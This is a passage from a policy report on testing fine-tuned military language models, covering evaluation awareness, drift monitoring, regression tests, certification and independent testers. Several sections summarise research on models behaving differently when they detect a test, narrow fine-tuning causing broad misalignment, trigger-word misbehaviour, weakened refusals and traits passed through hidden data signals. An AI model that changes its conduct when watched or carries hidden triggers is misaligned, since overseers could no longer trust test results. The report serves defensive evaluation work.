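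When a model recognises an operational test, how much this affects the results depends on what the testers are measuring. Recognising the test won't help a model read a poor scan that it otherwise couldn't, but it could change the model's effort, its honesty about what it has done, and its willingness to follow rules. A realistic test is therefore still good evidence of what a model can do, but weaker evidence of how it will behave in service.

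A larger test doesn't solve the problem. If a model took shortcuts on 7 percent of tasks in a trial and 34 percent in service, a trial of 1,000 tasks would measure the trial rate to within about 1.6 percentage points but would not show how high the rate was in service.

Military exercises contain many clues that could reveal a test to a model, such as invented countries, tidy storylines and messages that often carry the word "exercise" so that nobody mistakes them for real orders. Removing that label from the network would be dangerous, but testers can use software to remove it from the model's copy. Changing the format of the questions may not be enough to hide the test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes models that recognize a test by its layout, such as multiple-choice questions, from models that infer it from the situation, and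 its title describes a shift from the first to the second as models grow.

Testers can check for the effect by running the same tasks with and without a sentence announcing a test, as in the Fable experiment. If the results differ, they shouldn't use the trial to predict conduct in service. If the results are the same, the model may be unaffected, or it may have recognised the test both times. Testers who have the model's weights can also try to make it behave as it would in service. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who adjusted the internal activity of a specially trained model so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. An army could try this on a model built from public weights, but probably not on one that runs on a vendor's servers.

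Developers may not be able to train test awareness away. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes removing examples of test awareness from the early training data, only to see it rise again later in training. He expects this to be the default for anyone who trains modern models with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

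### What would work in the first days of a war

Testers can prepare by deliberately including unfamiliar tasks. They might keep every document about the Arctic out of the fine-tuning data and then test the model on an Arctic campaign. People who haven't seen the training data should write the tasks, and developers shouldn't tune the model on the results, or the tasks will no longer be unfamiliar. This is the only way to estimate the 15 percent failure rate in the example before a war starts. But the writers can include only surprises they have thought of, and they may not have thought of the enemy's opening move.

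Once the model is in service, software can watch for drift in its inputs. A common method converts each input into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and measures how far it lies from the test tasks. Suppose 20 percent of inputs are normally far enough away to count as unfamiliar, and an alarm sounds if 30 or more of the latest 100 are. In peacetime, a batch of 100 would set off the alarm by chance about 1 percent of the time. If the unfamiliar share jumped to 70 percent, the first full batch would almost certainly set it off.

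That is fast, but it isn't very informative on the first day of a war, because everyone at the headquarters already knows the work has changed. The alarm doesn't show whether the answers are wrong. It would also miss the report about the bridging regiment and any planted report that imitates the usual style.

Human review of a random sample of real work measures failures directly and gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. If experts review 100 of a day's 1,000 outputs and raise the alarm at nine or more failures, they have a 79 percent chance of noticing that the failure rate has risen from 4.6 to 11.1 percent, and about a 4 percent chance of a false alarm on a normal day. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take 25 hours of expert time. The National Academies endorse an earlier commission's call for continuous testing that includes monitoring a system's behaviour in operation. For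 written work, sampled review is probably the best way to do that monitoring.

In the first days of a war, however, the experts will have other duties and may not yet know the right answers. Checking a summary against its sources won't reveal that one of those sources was planted, and 100 reviews can easily miss a rare error that matters more than all the others.

The last remedy is to have the certificate lapse when the model is used outside its operating envelope. The envelope could list the task types, languages, kinds of document and region that the testers sampled, and set a limit on unfamiliar work, such as the 23 percent in the example. Callahan argues that knowing a system's validated limits lets commanders make better-informed judgments. A lapsed certificate wouldn't switch the model off, and a commander short of staff would probably keep using it, so the envelope is useful only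 if the headquarters has decided beforehand what to do when the certificate lapses.

A limit on unfamiliar inputs also fails when the inputs look the same but the right answers have changed. The certificate should therefore also lapse for the affected tasks after certain events, such as the outbreak of fighting or the enemy's first use of a new tactic, without waiting for statistics. The staff could still use the model to draft routine messages, but an officer would read the original reports behind every intelligence summary. That may be impossible with 3,000 tasks a day, in which case the staff would have to choose which summaries to check. They should practise this in the brigade trial.

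## When does a retrained model need a new operational test?

A fielded language model needs a full new operational test when its base model or its mission changes. After smaller changes, a lighter test is often enough, ranging from an automated rerun of old tasks to a short trial with a few staffs. Every retraining still requires some testing, because training a model on one subject can change how it behaves on others.

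### How much old evidence survives

Suppose a brigade's staff model has passed its operational test, and the testers have kept the 600 tasks they used and the scored answers.

The smallest common change is a new document in the library. The testers can repeat only the search step for all 600 tasks, which takes minutes. If a new bridging manual changes the retrieved passages for 40 of them, the model's input for the other 560 is unchanged, so those results still count. The testers rerun the 40, update any answers in the key that the manual has made outdated, and write new tasks about its contents.

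The instructions are part of the input for every task, so editing them means that any of the earlier test results may no longer hold unless an administrator restores the old wording.

Compression means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. It slightly shifts the score of every token, so answers are most likely to change where two tokens were nearly tied. Developers often compress a model after training it, as FitzGerald and colleagues did with EdgeRunner. If testers use the uncompressed model, they are testing a different version from the one on the soldier's laptop.

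Old test results are at best a rough guide to how a model will perform after further fine-tuning, and they are no guide to how a new base model will perform. Testers can still use the same scenarios, answer keys, and trained graders. They can also reuse the record of how well staffs plan without the model, provided the staffs' training and other tools haven't changed.

A change of mission or user can make earlier test results irrelevant even if the model version stays the same. For example, a model that passed its test with brigade planners has not been tested with medics.

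### Abilities lost in fine-tuning

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Sixteen were popular downloads for mathematics or coding, and the researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a meal. The mathematics models' average score on a hard competition rose from 11 to 56 percent, but their score for following instructions, such as writing only in lowercase, fell from 71 to 53 percent. One nutrition model replied to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate figure. Across all the general tests, scores fell by 33 points on average.

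General benchmarks can miss such losses. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured a wide range of abilities in seven models before and after fine-tuning them on legal and medical material. After legal training, a model with 80 billion weights scored slightly higher on general knowledge and on following instructions, but its performance in other languages fell by 16 percent. An army that tested the model only in English would have missed this decline before using it with allies who speak other languages.

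The training method also matters. In a matched comparison, training on example answers lowered abilities by about 13 percent on average, while training on people's preferences between answers lowered them by about 3 percent. Training a model on analysts' rankings of answers may therefore do less damage than training it on new example answers.

Other researchers found much smaller losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) examined almost 30 combinations of model and training and mostly found low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier studies had reported. In *TARS* (2026), training a small image-and-text model to recognise particular animals and insects lowered its score on a general test by at most two points. FitzGerald and colleagues found almost no significant general loss in EdgeRunner, after more than 40 full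 training runs in which very small weight adjustments gave the best results.

These findings are compatible. Careful developers can avoid most general loss, but many don't, and a general benchmark won't reveal every loss. Testers can't tell from the developer's description of the training which case they have.

### Weakened safeguards and broader misbehaviour

Developers train general-purpose models to refuse harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models using ordinary, harmless training data. For 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. Training on general instructions usually had this effect, while training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly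 didn't.

The researchers also repeated each training run, changing only random choices such as the order of the examples. Harmful compliance typically differed by 5 points between these runs, and by as much as 26. A developer who repeats last month's procedure exactly can therefore get a model with weaker safeguards, so a good test result for one model doesn't carry over to the next.

According to *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning also had mixed effects, making one family of models safer and three others less safe, with no significant benefit overall.

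Narrow training can also cause misbehaviour unrelated to its subject. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 20 percent of the time, while the original never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, perhaps for a lesson. The researchers suspect the model learns the apparent intent behind the examples.

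An army wouldn't knowingly train a staff model on sabotage, but it might train one on archives that contain many mistakes. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which training on errors made by real people also caused broad misbehaviour. Those models tended to become incoherent as well, which testers would probably notice. A model that misbehaves only when a certain word appears in the request is harder to catch, because an ordinary test could easily leave out that word. Betley and colleagues produced such models deliberately.

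Fine-tuning on the same data can change some models' behaviour far more than others'. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause broad misbehaviour. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B. Matched datasets with good answers to the same questions caused almost no shift. Two models, including Ministral, also lost more than five points of general ability, so some of their bad answers may have been mistakes rather than misalignment.

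Qwen's result is encouraging, but the researchers suggest that their training method may have left much of that model unchanged. Another method might affect it more. They also found that, among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on a common eight-question test, 68 percent differed substantially on at least one of eight behaviours, most often deception. Testers should therefore score each behaviour separately.

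Inspecting the training data doesn't replace testing the retrained model. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misbehaving model wrote sequences of numbers, and researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misbehave. This matters for military models because developers often use one language model to write training data for another, as EdgeRunner's developers did.

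### Showing that nothing important got worse

A regression test reruns a fixed set of tasks after a change. Finding no significant drop doesn't show that an update is harmless, just as EdgeRunner's ties with GPT-5 don't show that the two models perform equally well. Testers need to set the largest acceptable drop in advance and show that the actual drop is smaller.

Suppose the old version succeeds on 90 percent of tasks, and the testers will accept a fall of less than 3 points. They want a version that has fallen by 3 points to have only a 5 percent chance of passing, and an unchanged version to have an 80 percent chance. The number of tasks is:

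n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × v / 0.03²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5 percent and the 80 percent. If each version gets its own random set of tasks, v is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, and n is about 1,240 tasks per version.

If both versions do the same tasks, v is the share of tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails. Tasks on which both succeed or both fail don't help show which is better. If that share is 8 percent, the testers need only about 550 tasks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a similar reduction when comparing models on a public ranking, where using the same tasks typically cut the number needed by a factor of 2.15. The results of two versions of one model may match more often than those of two different models, which would make the reduction larger.

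It also saves experts' time. If the two versions' answers differ in substance on 110 of the 550 tasks, experts can grade only the 220 answers to those tasks, which takes 55 hours at 15 minutes each. Grading all 1,100 answers would take 275 hours. The experts should also check a sample of the answers that software has sorted as equivalent.

Even with this design, a small test can miss real differences. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes a comparison of two video question-answering methods on 200 questions. On 35 of the questions, exactly one of the two methods was right. A test of that size could reliably detect only a difference of 8.3 points or more. Planning tools can also make a test too small. Kotawala found that in three of five common formulas and calculators, a natural shortcut for shared tasks gives half the number of tasks needed.

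Because a language model's answers vary, testers also need to know how often the old version answers the same question differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. It also uses positive controls, which are changes known to have an effect. For a staff model, the testers could remove a manual from the library and check that the regression test detects the change.

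Passing many separate tests is hard even for a good model. If testers apply the 3-point limit to ten types of task, and an unchanged version has an 80 percent chance of passing each one, it will pass all ten only 11 percent of the time. Raising the chance for each type to 98 percent would take about 1,220 tasks per type. Strict limits are therefore practical for a few serious types, or for tasks that software can mark.

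Small losses can also add up. On a 550-task test, an update that lowers the model's score by one percentage point has about an even chance of passing. Six such updates could take the score from 90 to 84 percent without any of them failing. Testers should compare each new version with the last one that went through a full operational test, not just with the version before it.

### How a test set wears out

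An independent test set loses value each time testers use it. If the testers tell the developers which tasks the model failed, the developers will fix those failures, and the score will rise faster than the model improves.

Even if developers see only a score, it reveals some information about the test. Suppose they submit 20 candidate versions, each with a true success rate of 90 percent, and keep the one that scores best on 500 tasks. If chance affects each score independently, the winner will score about 92.5 percent. Related versions share many errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the winner's score would still overstate its true success rate.

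The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024), a study for the test directorate, warns that public test sets may quickly become useless because developers will probably train on them. It recommends private sets for each type of task.

A private test set also needs new tasks over time. The testers could replace the 150 oldest of their 600 tasks after each major update, so that no task is used more than four times. They can give the retired tasks to the developers for regression testing. New tasks may be easier or harder than old ones, so the testers should also run an archived version of the model on them. If the new version does much better than the archived one on old tasks but not on new ones, the old tasks probably no longer measure performance reliably.

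Testers can draw fresh tasks from a headquarters' real requests. Experts who review a random sample of those requests already establish the right answers, and the requests reflect what officers ask now, which may have changed since the testers wrote the first set.

### A test to match the change

Matching the test to the change would put most of the effort where the old evidence is weakest:

| Change | Test before general release | Likely duration |
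|---|---|---|
| New documents, minor edits to instructions | Automatic regression tests | Hours |
| Compression, rewritten instructions, further fine-tuning of the same base model | Full regression tests, expert grading, and a trial with a few staffs | One to three weeks |
| New base model, new mission or new kind of user | Full operational test | A month or more |

For the smallest changes, testers can identify the affected tasks, as with the bridging manual. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) describes more general methods for choosing which tests to rerun when one module of a system changes. The best method beat random selection on one measure for the same amount of testing, but the evidence that it caught more of the problems was inconclusive.

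The short trial checks whether officers still catch the model's mistakes, since a retrained model may make more plausible ones. With 20 planted errors for each of four staffs, a catch rate of 60 percent would have a margin of error of about 11 points, or more if the staffs differed a lot. The trial would therefore detect a large drop in the catch rate but not a slight one.

The rules should also let testers move a change up a level. Suppose repeated runs of the old version disagree on 4 percent of tasks, and a supposedly minor edit raises disagreement to 12 percent. The testers should treat the edit as a medium change, because it has clearly done more than its author intended. This decision should be theirs because a developer in a hurry will be tempted to call every change minor.

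American test policy is only partly ready for models that are retrained often. GAO found in 2025 that the rules for buying software included some elements of repeated testing in short cycles, but the rules for major weapon programs largely didn't. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, says command software used to receive an upgrade every couple of years, and each upgrade went through developmental and operational tests. He says AI updates may come "in hours and days, not months and years".

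Shanahan also suggested training people to test AI within their own units, because nobody can send every update to a central facility during a war. They could run the automatic tests and the smallest user trials. They couldn't replace a full test of a new base model, and the department would need such tests often because it wants to field new models within 30 days. One compromise is to change the base model only once or twice a year and update the documents and instructions in between.

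### Silent running, staged release and rollback

Before officers start using a new version, it can receive every request alongside the old one, while officers see only the old version's answers. In a headquarters with 1,000 requests a day, this gives 7,000 direct comparisons in a week. Because the requests are real, they reflect the actual mix of work and contain few clues that the model is being tested. The experts can grade a random sample of the cases where the answers differ.

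Silent running doesn't show how officers would react to the new answers, and it works poorly in long conversations because each follow-up question responds to what the old version wrote. If the model can send messages or change records, the silent copy must not be able to do so.

The next step is a staged release. One randomly chosen brigade out of 12 might use the new version for two weeks, then four brigades, then all 12, so a bad version would reach only a twelfth of the force in the first stage. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), both former heads of the test directorate, support something similar in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. They would test each change as developers make it and let frontline units try updates, but "always in a controlled and reversible way".

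Switching back to the old version doesn't fully reverse a release. The bad version's summaries may already be in plans, messages and the document library, where the old version will retrieve them and repeat their errors. The system therefore needs to record which version wrote each document, so that staff can find and check the suspect ones.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical device software that manufacturers keep retraining. Normally, a manufacturer needs new clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve certain changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan".

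Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the manufacturer uses the plan to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission if they pass the tests. Other changes are subject to the normal rules.

A plan agreed in advance would suit a staff model that developers retrain every quarter on new doctrine. The developer and the testers would agree on the kind of data, the training method, the regression tests and the largest acceptable drop in test results. The plan would have to require testing every resulting model, since identical training runs can produce different safeguards. It would work poorly for a new base model, because nobody can describe in advance the effects of replacing all the weights.

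The comparison is also limited because the FDA has the legal power to keep an unapproved device off the market, while the test directorate only reports its findings. A military developer would have to follow an agreed plan only if the contract or the department's own rules required it.

### Security accreditation is a separate question

Before a program can run on a government network, officials must decide whether it would put the network at risk. This security accreditation, called an authority to operate, can take 12 to 18 months, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If developers release a new version every six months, the version under review will be two or three versions old by the time it is approved. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers in which nobody reported a process shorter than six months. Offices are supposed to accept each other's approvals, but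 they often repeat the whole review.

Kane and Chaudhry want provisional accreditation, backed by continuous network monitoring, to become the normal route for models that change often. But they would keep the evaluation of a model's capabilities as an independent check and repeat its adversarial tests for each new version. They argue that a model "has no business in a targeting cell" if its accuracy has never been demonstrated against human analysts, even if it cleared security quickly.

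There is a strong case for speeding up only the security review. Much of it concerns the servers, accounts and connections around the model, which may not change when the weights do. Monitoring software can also spot many intrusions as they happen, but it does not flag a plausible false sentence from the model. The security review and the operational test do overlap, however. A new version may be easier to manipulate through hidden instructions, which puts the network at risk if the model can also send messages or run programs, so both should include tests for this kind of manipulation.

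### Freezing a version or fielding the new one

A commander could avoid retesting by freezing the tested version. This keeps the test results applicable to the model in use, but that model becomes outdated as newer ones improve. Shanahan warned that an AI system without regular updates could become "worse than not having AI in the first place", particularly in a war, when the enemy is adapting too.

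The cost of each policy depends on how often updates go wrong. Suppose a headquarters gives its model 10,000 tasks a month and receives a new version every six months. Nine updates in ten lower the failure rate from 5 to 4 percent, and the tenth raises it to 9 percent. A test takes six weeks and always identifies the bad version. Compared with keeping the old version, the average results over six months are:

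| Policy | Failures avoided by good updates | Failures added by bad updates | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | 540 | 240 | 300 |
| Test first, then release | 405 | 0 | 405 |
| Release at once, test meanwhile, roll back if bad | 540 | 60 | 480 |

Releasing the update immediately and testing it in parallel works best if all failures matter equally. But if the failures from a bad update are more than 2.25 times as harmful as the ones a good update prevents, testing first is better. Releasing without any test is then also worse than keeping the old version.

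Parallel testing therefore suits routine drafting, but a headquarters should wait for the test before using the new version for intelligence estimates. If it can run both versions at once, it can send drafting requests to the new one and everything else to the old one.

### What the certificate would contain

A certificate for a changing model has to make clear which changes it survives. One for the brigade model might read as follows:

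| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Codes identifying the exact weights, instructions, document library, search program, filters and settings |
| Operating envelope | Summaries and intelligence estimates, in English, for trained brigade staffs in Europe, with at most 23 percent unfamiliar tasks |
| Criteria and results | Required: at least 95 percent of summaries free of serious errors, with 90 percent confidence. Found: 388 of 400 |
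| Permitted changes | New manuals and minor edits to instructions, if the regression tests show a fall of less than 3 points |
| Expiry | Six months after the test, or after ten permitted changes, whichever comes first |
| Retest triggers | Further fine-tuning, compression, a new base model, a new mission, the outbreak of fighting, or a failed regression test |

The identifying codes are short strings that software calculates from each file. If anyone alters a file, its code changes, so an administrator can check in seconds whether the running version is the one on the certificate. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor would have to supply the codes, and the army would need a contractual right to verify them.

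The expiry date is partly a judgment, since no formula shows when old evidence stops being useful. Six months would match the pace of new versions in the example, and the limit of ten changes guards against small losses adding up. If a new version falls outside the permitted changes, the certificate covers only the old one, so the headquarters should keep the old version ready to run until the new one passes its own test.

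## Who could test these models independently?

The armed services' operational test agencies are best placed to test fine-tuned language models, because they already run trials with troops and don't answer to the developer. They would need specialists in language models, a contractual right to examine the models, and an outside body to check and publish their results. The test directorate is the obvious choice for that role, but it has lost most of its civilian posts and taken its reports off its public website.

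### Five questions about independence

To judge how independent a tester is, it helps to ask who pays, who picks the tasks, who holds the test data, who can see the weights and training data, and who may publish. A university is a separate organisation from the company whose model it tests, but if the company pays for the test, chooses the questions and can veto publication, the company controls the result.

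| Tester | Who pays? | Who picks the tasks? | Who holds the test data? | Can the tester see weights and training data? | Who decides on publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor running its own benchmark | The company | The company | The company | Yes | The company |
| Program office | The program | The program, often with the company | The program | If the contract allows | The program and its superiors |
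| Operational test agency | The service | The agency | The agency | If the contract allows | Mostly the service |
| Test directorate | The department | The agency, with the directorate's approval | The agency, which shares it | If the contract allows | Congress, by law |

The only strength of a vendor's benchmark is the tester's access to the model. EdgeRunner's developers, for example, knew their model thoroughly, but they also controlled the questions and the results. The Pentagon relies on such benchmarks instead of owning the methods and equipment it would need to check them, an arrangement Kane and Chaudhry call "rent-a-bench."

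A program office belongs to the government, but its manager is responsible for delivering the product. A manager who has promised to field a model by June has a reason to choose tasks the model will pass. An operational test agency picks its own tasks and withholds them from the developer. But it belongs to the service that wants the system, and that service's leaders largely decide what outsiders learn about the results. The directorate's separate review is meant to compensate for this.

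No government tester is guaranteed access to a language model's internals. The Pentagon's AI manual requires access to training data but does not cover generative AI, so access depends on the terms of each contract.

### What the 2025 cuts did to the test directorate

In May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the directorate to stop doing anything the law didn't require. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended all contractor support within seven days. Before the order, 106 of its 126 authorised civilian posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, reporting on a GAO review of June 2026. A defence official at the time gave a lower total of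 94 staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. He said these wasted resources and made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. He argued that removing them would reduce bureaucracy, save more than $300 million a year, and make the forces more lethal, ready and efficient, in support of what he called an America First defence strategy. In a video that DefenseScoop quoted, he said the aim was "that warfighters get what they need faster".

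Most of that saving would have to come from contracts and other spending, because cutting 96 civilian posts saves only $24 million a year, even at $250,000 a post. The memo allowed the directorate to ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary. By May 2026 the department had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts, according to a letter to Hegseth released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

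The office has recovered a little. GAO counted 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026. The office also oversees fewer programs, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years at 237 or more. Even with the shorter list, it went from about one civilian post for every two programs to one for every four.

Some of the 92 programs that make up the difference had finished testing, ended or merged, so they no longer needed scrutiny. The directorate judged its oversight of the rest unnecessary, and some of those decisions are open to question. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* counts operational testing separately and finds a fall from 251 programs to 152. The directorate dropped the Next Generation Squad Weapon program, which includes the Army's new rifle, although Congress created the directorate partly because of an earlier rifle.

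The staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when contractor support ended, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, runs the department's test-data repository. They lost secure workspace as well. All three problems would hamper oversight of a language model fine-tuned on classified documents, because the staff would need to understand the model, compare each version's results with earlier ones, and read those results in a secure room.

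The reorganisation also closed the unit that handled emerging technologies, according to Military Times, while new cyber and space units grew faster than most of the office. The cyber unit could help test for hidden instructions and poisoned documents, but it is less suited to testing whether brigade staffs write better plans with the models.

Much of GAO's evidence comes from staff who have an interest in a larger office, and Military Times notes that the review describes a risk but doesn't confirm that any fault reached troops undetected. But an office that examines fewer weapons will also find fewer such faults, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the cuts did no harm.

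A language model might not reach the directorate's list. The department's fast-track route for new equipment, called the middle tier of acquisition, skips many of the usual steps. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route were on the list. Staff told GAO they feared the services could use the route to avoid operational tests, and GAO asked whether Congress should add such programs to the directorate's legal duties.

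Congress has pushed back in a limited way. Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Secretary to request enough money for the directorate to do its legal duties, and for support from federally funded research centres. A separate spending law gave the directorate 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but it hadn't done so by May 2026.

### The withdrawn reports

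On 30 July 2026 the directorate removed the links to its annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. The director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that an official said the reason was that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports.

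POGO argues that the removal appears to break two laws. One requires an unclassified version of the annual report, free of controls on who may read it. The other requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a public website. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth on 12 August to restore the reports and to answer 26 questions by 26 August. On 31 August, Defense News mentioned the deadline but did not mention a reply.

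Withdrawing these reports hides little from a foreign intelligence service, but it makes the record harder for voters and junior congressional staff to find. The reports were already unclassified, many of the files were still online on 17 August for anyone who knew the addresses, and POGO has posted copies. The security concern is still reasonable in principle, because AI can combine scattered findings much faster than an analyst can, and a published list of the tasks a staff model fails would show an enemy what to try.

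For a language model, the directorate could publish the version, the number of test tasks, the failure rate and its margin of error, and keep the failed tasks and successful attacks in a classified annex. It divided its report on the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle this way.

### The responsible AI office

The Super Intelligence Office also oversees whether the department uses AI responsibly. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the office's Responsible AI Division is meant to speed adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to remove policy barriers. The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That month the department reported 378 uses of AI.

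Three people can write guidance and help program offices follow it, but they can't run a brigade trial. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office began to build clearer testing processes in spring 2026, then lost staff to a buyout program and an order to return to in-person work. GAO recommended addressing the staffing needs and giving the forum where officials discuss responsible AI clearer roles and a regular schedule.

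More staff wouldn't make the division independent. The head of the AI office reported to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the office's move to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose stated purpose was to drive AI adoption. The same Under Secretary runs the board that waives testing rules. A tester in the division who wanted to delay a popular model would have to persuade a chain of command whose task is to field it.

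### The evaluation team that Congress ordered

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), orders the Secretary to set up a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models across the department. The framework must cover performance standards, test procedures, security and how often to validate a model. The deadlines were 1 June 2026 for setting up the team, 1 June 2027 for the framework and 1 January 2028 for assessing every "major" AI system.

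A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military or administrative work, and is tied to an information system whose failure would cause serious harm. Maven would very probably qualify, and GenAI.mil might. Unlike the Pentagon's AI manual, the section makes no exception for generative AI, so it could give language models their first binding test procedures.

The team is less promising as a source of independent testing because, in effect, the people who buy and run the models would write the standards for judging them. The head of the AI office leads it, and its members come from the services' AI, information and buying offices, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff, and research and engineering. The section doesn't name the test directorate or the operational test agencies, though the Secretary may add them.

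Section 1534 provides for sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments for experimenting with AI. AI Law Wiki's page *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes a task force that would build them and set common requirements. Testers could attack a model in a sandbox without endangering a working network, but the sandbox would still need staff.

Neither existed in August 2026, according to Kane and Chaudhry, although the deadlines had passed. Every month of delay shortens the time between the framework and the first assessments, unless the 2028 date is postponed too.

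### Other possible testers

Organisations outside the chain that buys AI could do parts of the work:

| Tester | What it could test | Likely classification | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1533 team | Major AI systems, against its own framework | Any level its members can access | Head of the AI office, who answers to the Under Secretary |
| Federally funded research centres | Fine-tuned models, attacks, experiments with operators | Classified, at cleared laboratories | The agency that sponsors the work |
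| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Base models on general tasks | Mainly unclassified | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Testers in units | Updates, local documents, the unit's own tasks | That of the unit's network | The unit's commander |
| University centres | Test methods, general-purpose and open models | Mainly unclassified | The university and its funders |

Federally funded research centres are nonprofit organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. Kane and Chaudhry suggest that two such centres, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, could anchor military AI testing because they already do classified evaluations. They probably come closest to having both the right specialists and secure rooms. But the government funds them, and the seven-day order of 2025 showed how fast a Secretary can end contractor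 support. Multi-year funding from Congress, with a duty to report results to it, would protect them better than an ordinary contract with the office whose models they test.

NIST is a civilian agency that develops measurements and standards. In July 2026 it launched an AI Technology Evaluation that grades models in selected areas on data their developers can't get elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Withholding the data addresses the worry that a company has trained its model on the test. NIST could check a base model before the armed forces fine-tune it, and section 1533 requires procedures for the department to use other agencies' assessments. But fine-tuning may change the results, and a civilian laboratory can't easily supply brigade staffs working under time pressure. Kane and Chaudhry add that NIST's AI standards centre had published only draft guidance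 on automated benchmarks for language models.

Shanahan proposes training testers within units, which would place them close to the users and their current documents. They could rerun a regression test at a headquarters within an hour of an update. But a captain who tells a colonel that the staff's favourite tool has failed may get a worse performance review for it. The operational test agency could reduce that pressure by choosing the tasks, holding the answer key and receiving the scores directly. A clerk could then run the test without having to defend the result.

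Universities have the most freedom to publish and would be good at improving test methods, such as ways to correct a model judge's mistakes. Section 224 of the 2026 act directs the department to set up a National Security and Defense AI Institute at a university. Kane and Chaudhry point out that its mandate covers training people and basic research, which doesn't amount to a standing test organisation. A university that takes on classified work would give up some of its freedom to publish, which is its main advantage over the others.

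Section 6603 of the act separately requires the intelligence agencies' AI chief to set risk-weighted testing standards for public models that run in classified settings, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. Those standards could suit a model that drafts intelligence estimates, but an outside tester should still choose the questions because the standards would come from the community that uses the estimates.

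The most workable arrangement would divide the job. NIST would screen the base model, a research centre would attack and measure the fine-tuned version, and an operational test agency would run the trial with staffs. The directorate would approve the plan and report to Congress. Each organisation has weaknesses that another could partly cover, but one organisation would have to keep the tasks, results and version records together so that testers didn't have to start from scratch with every new model.

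### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

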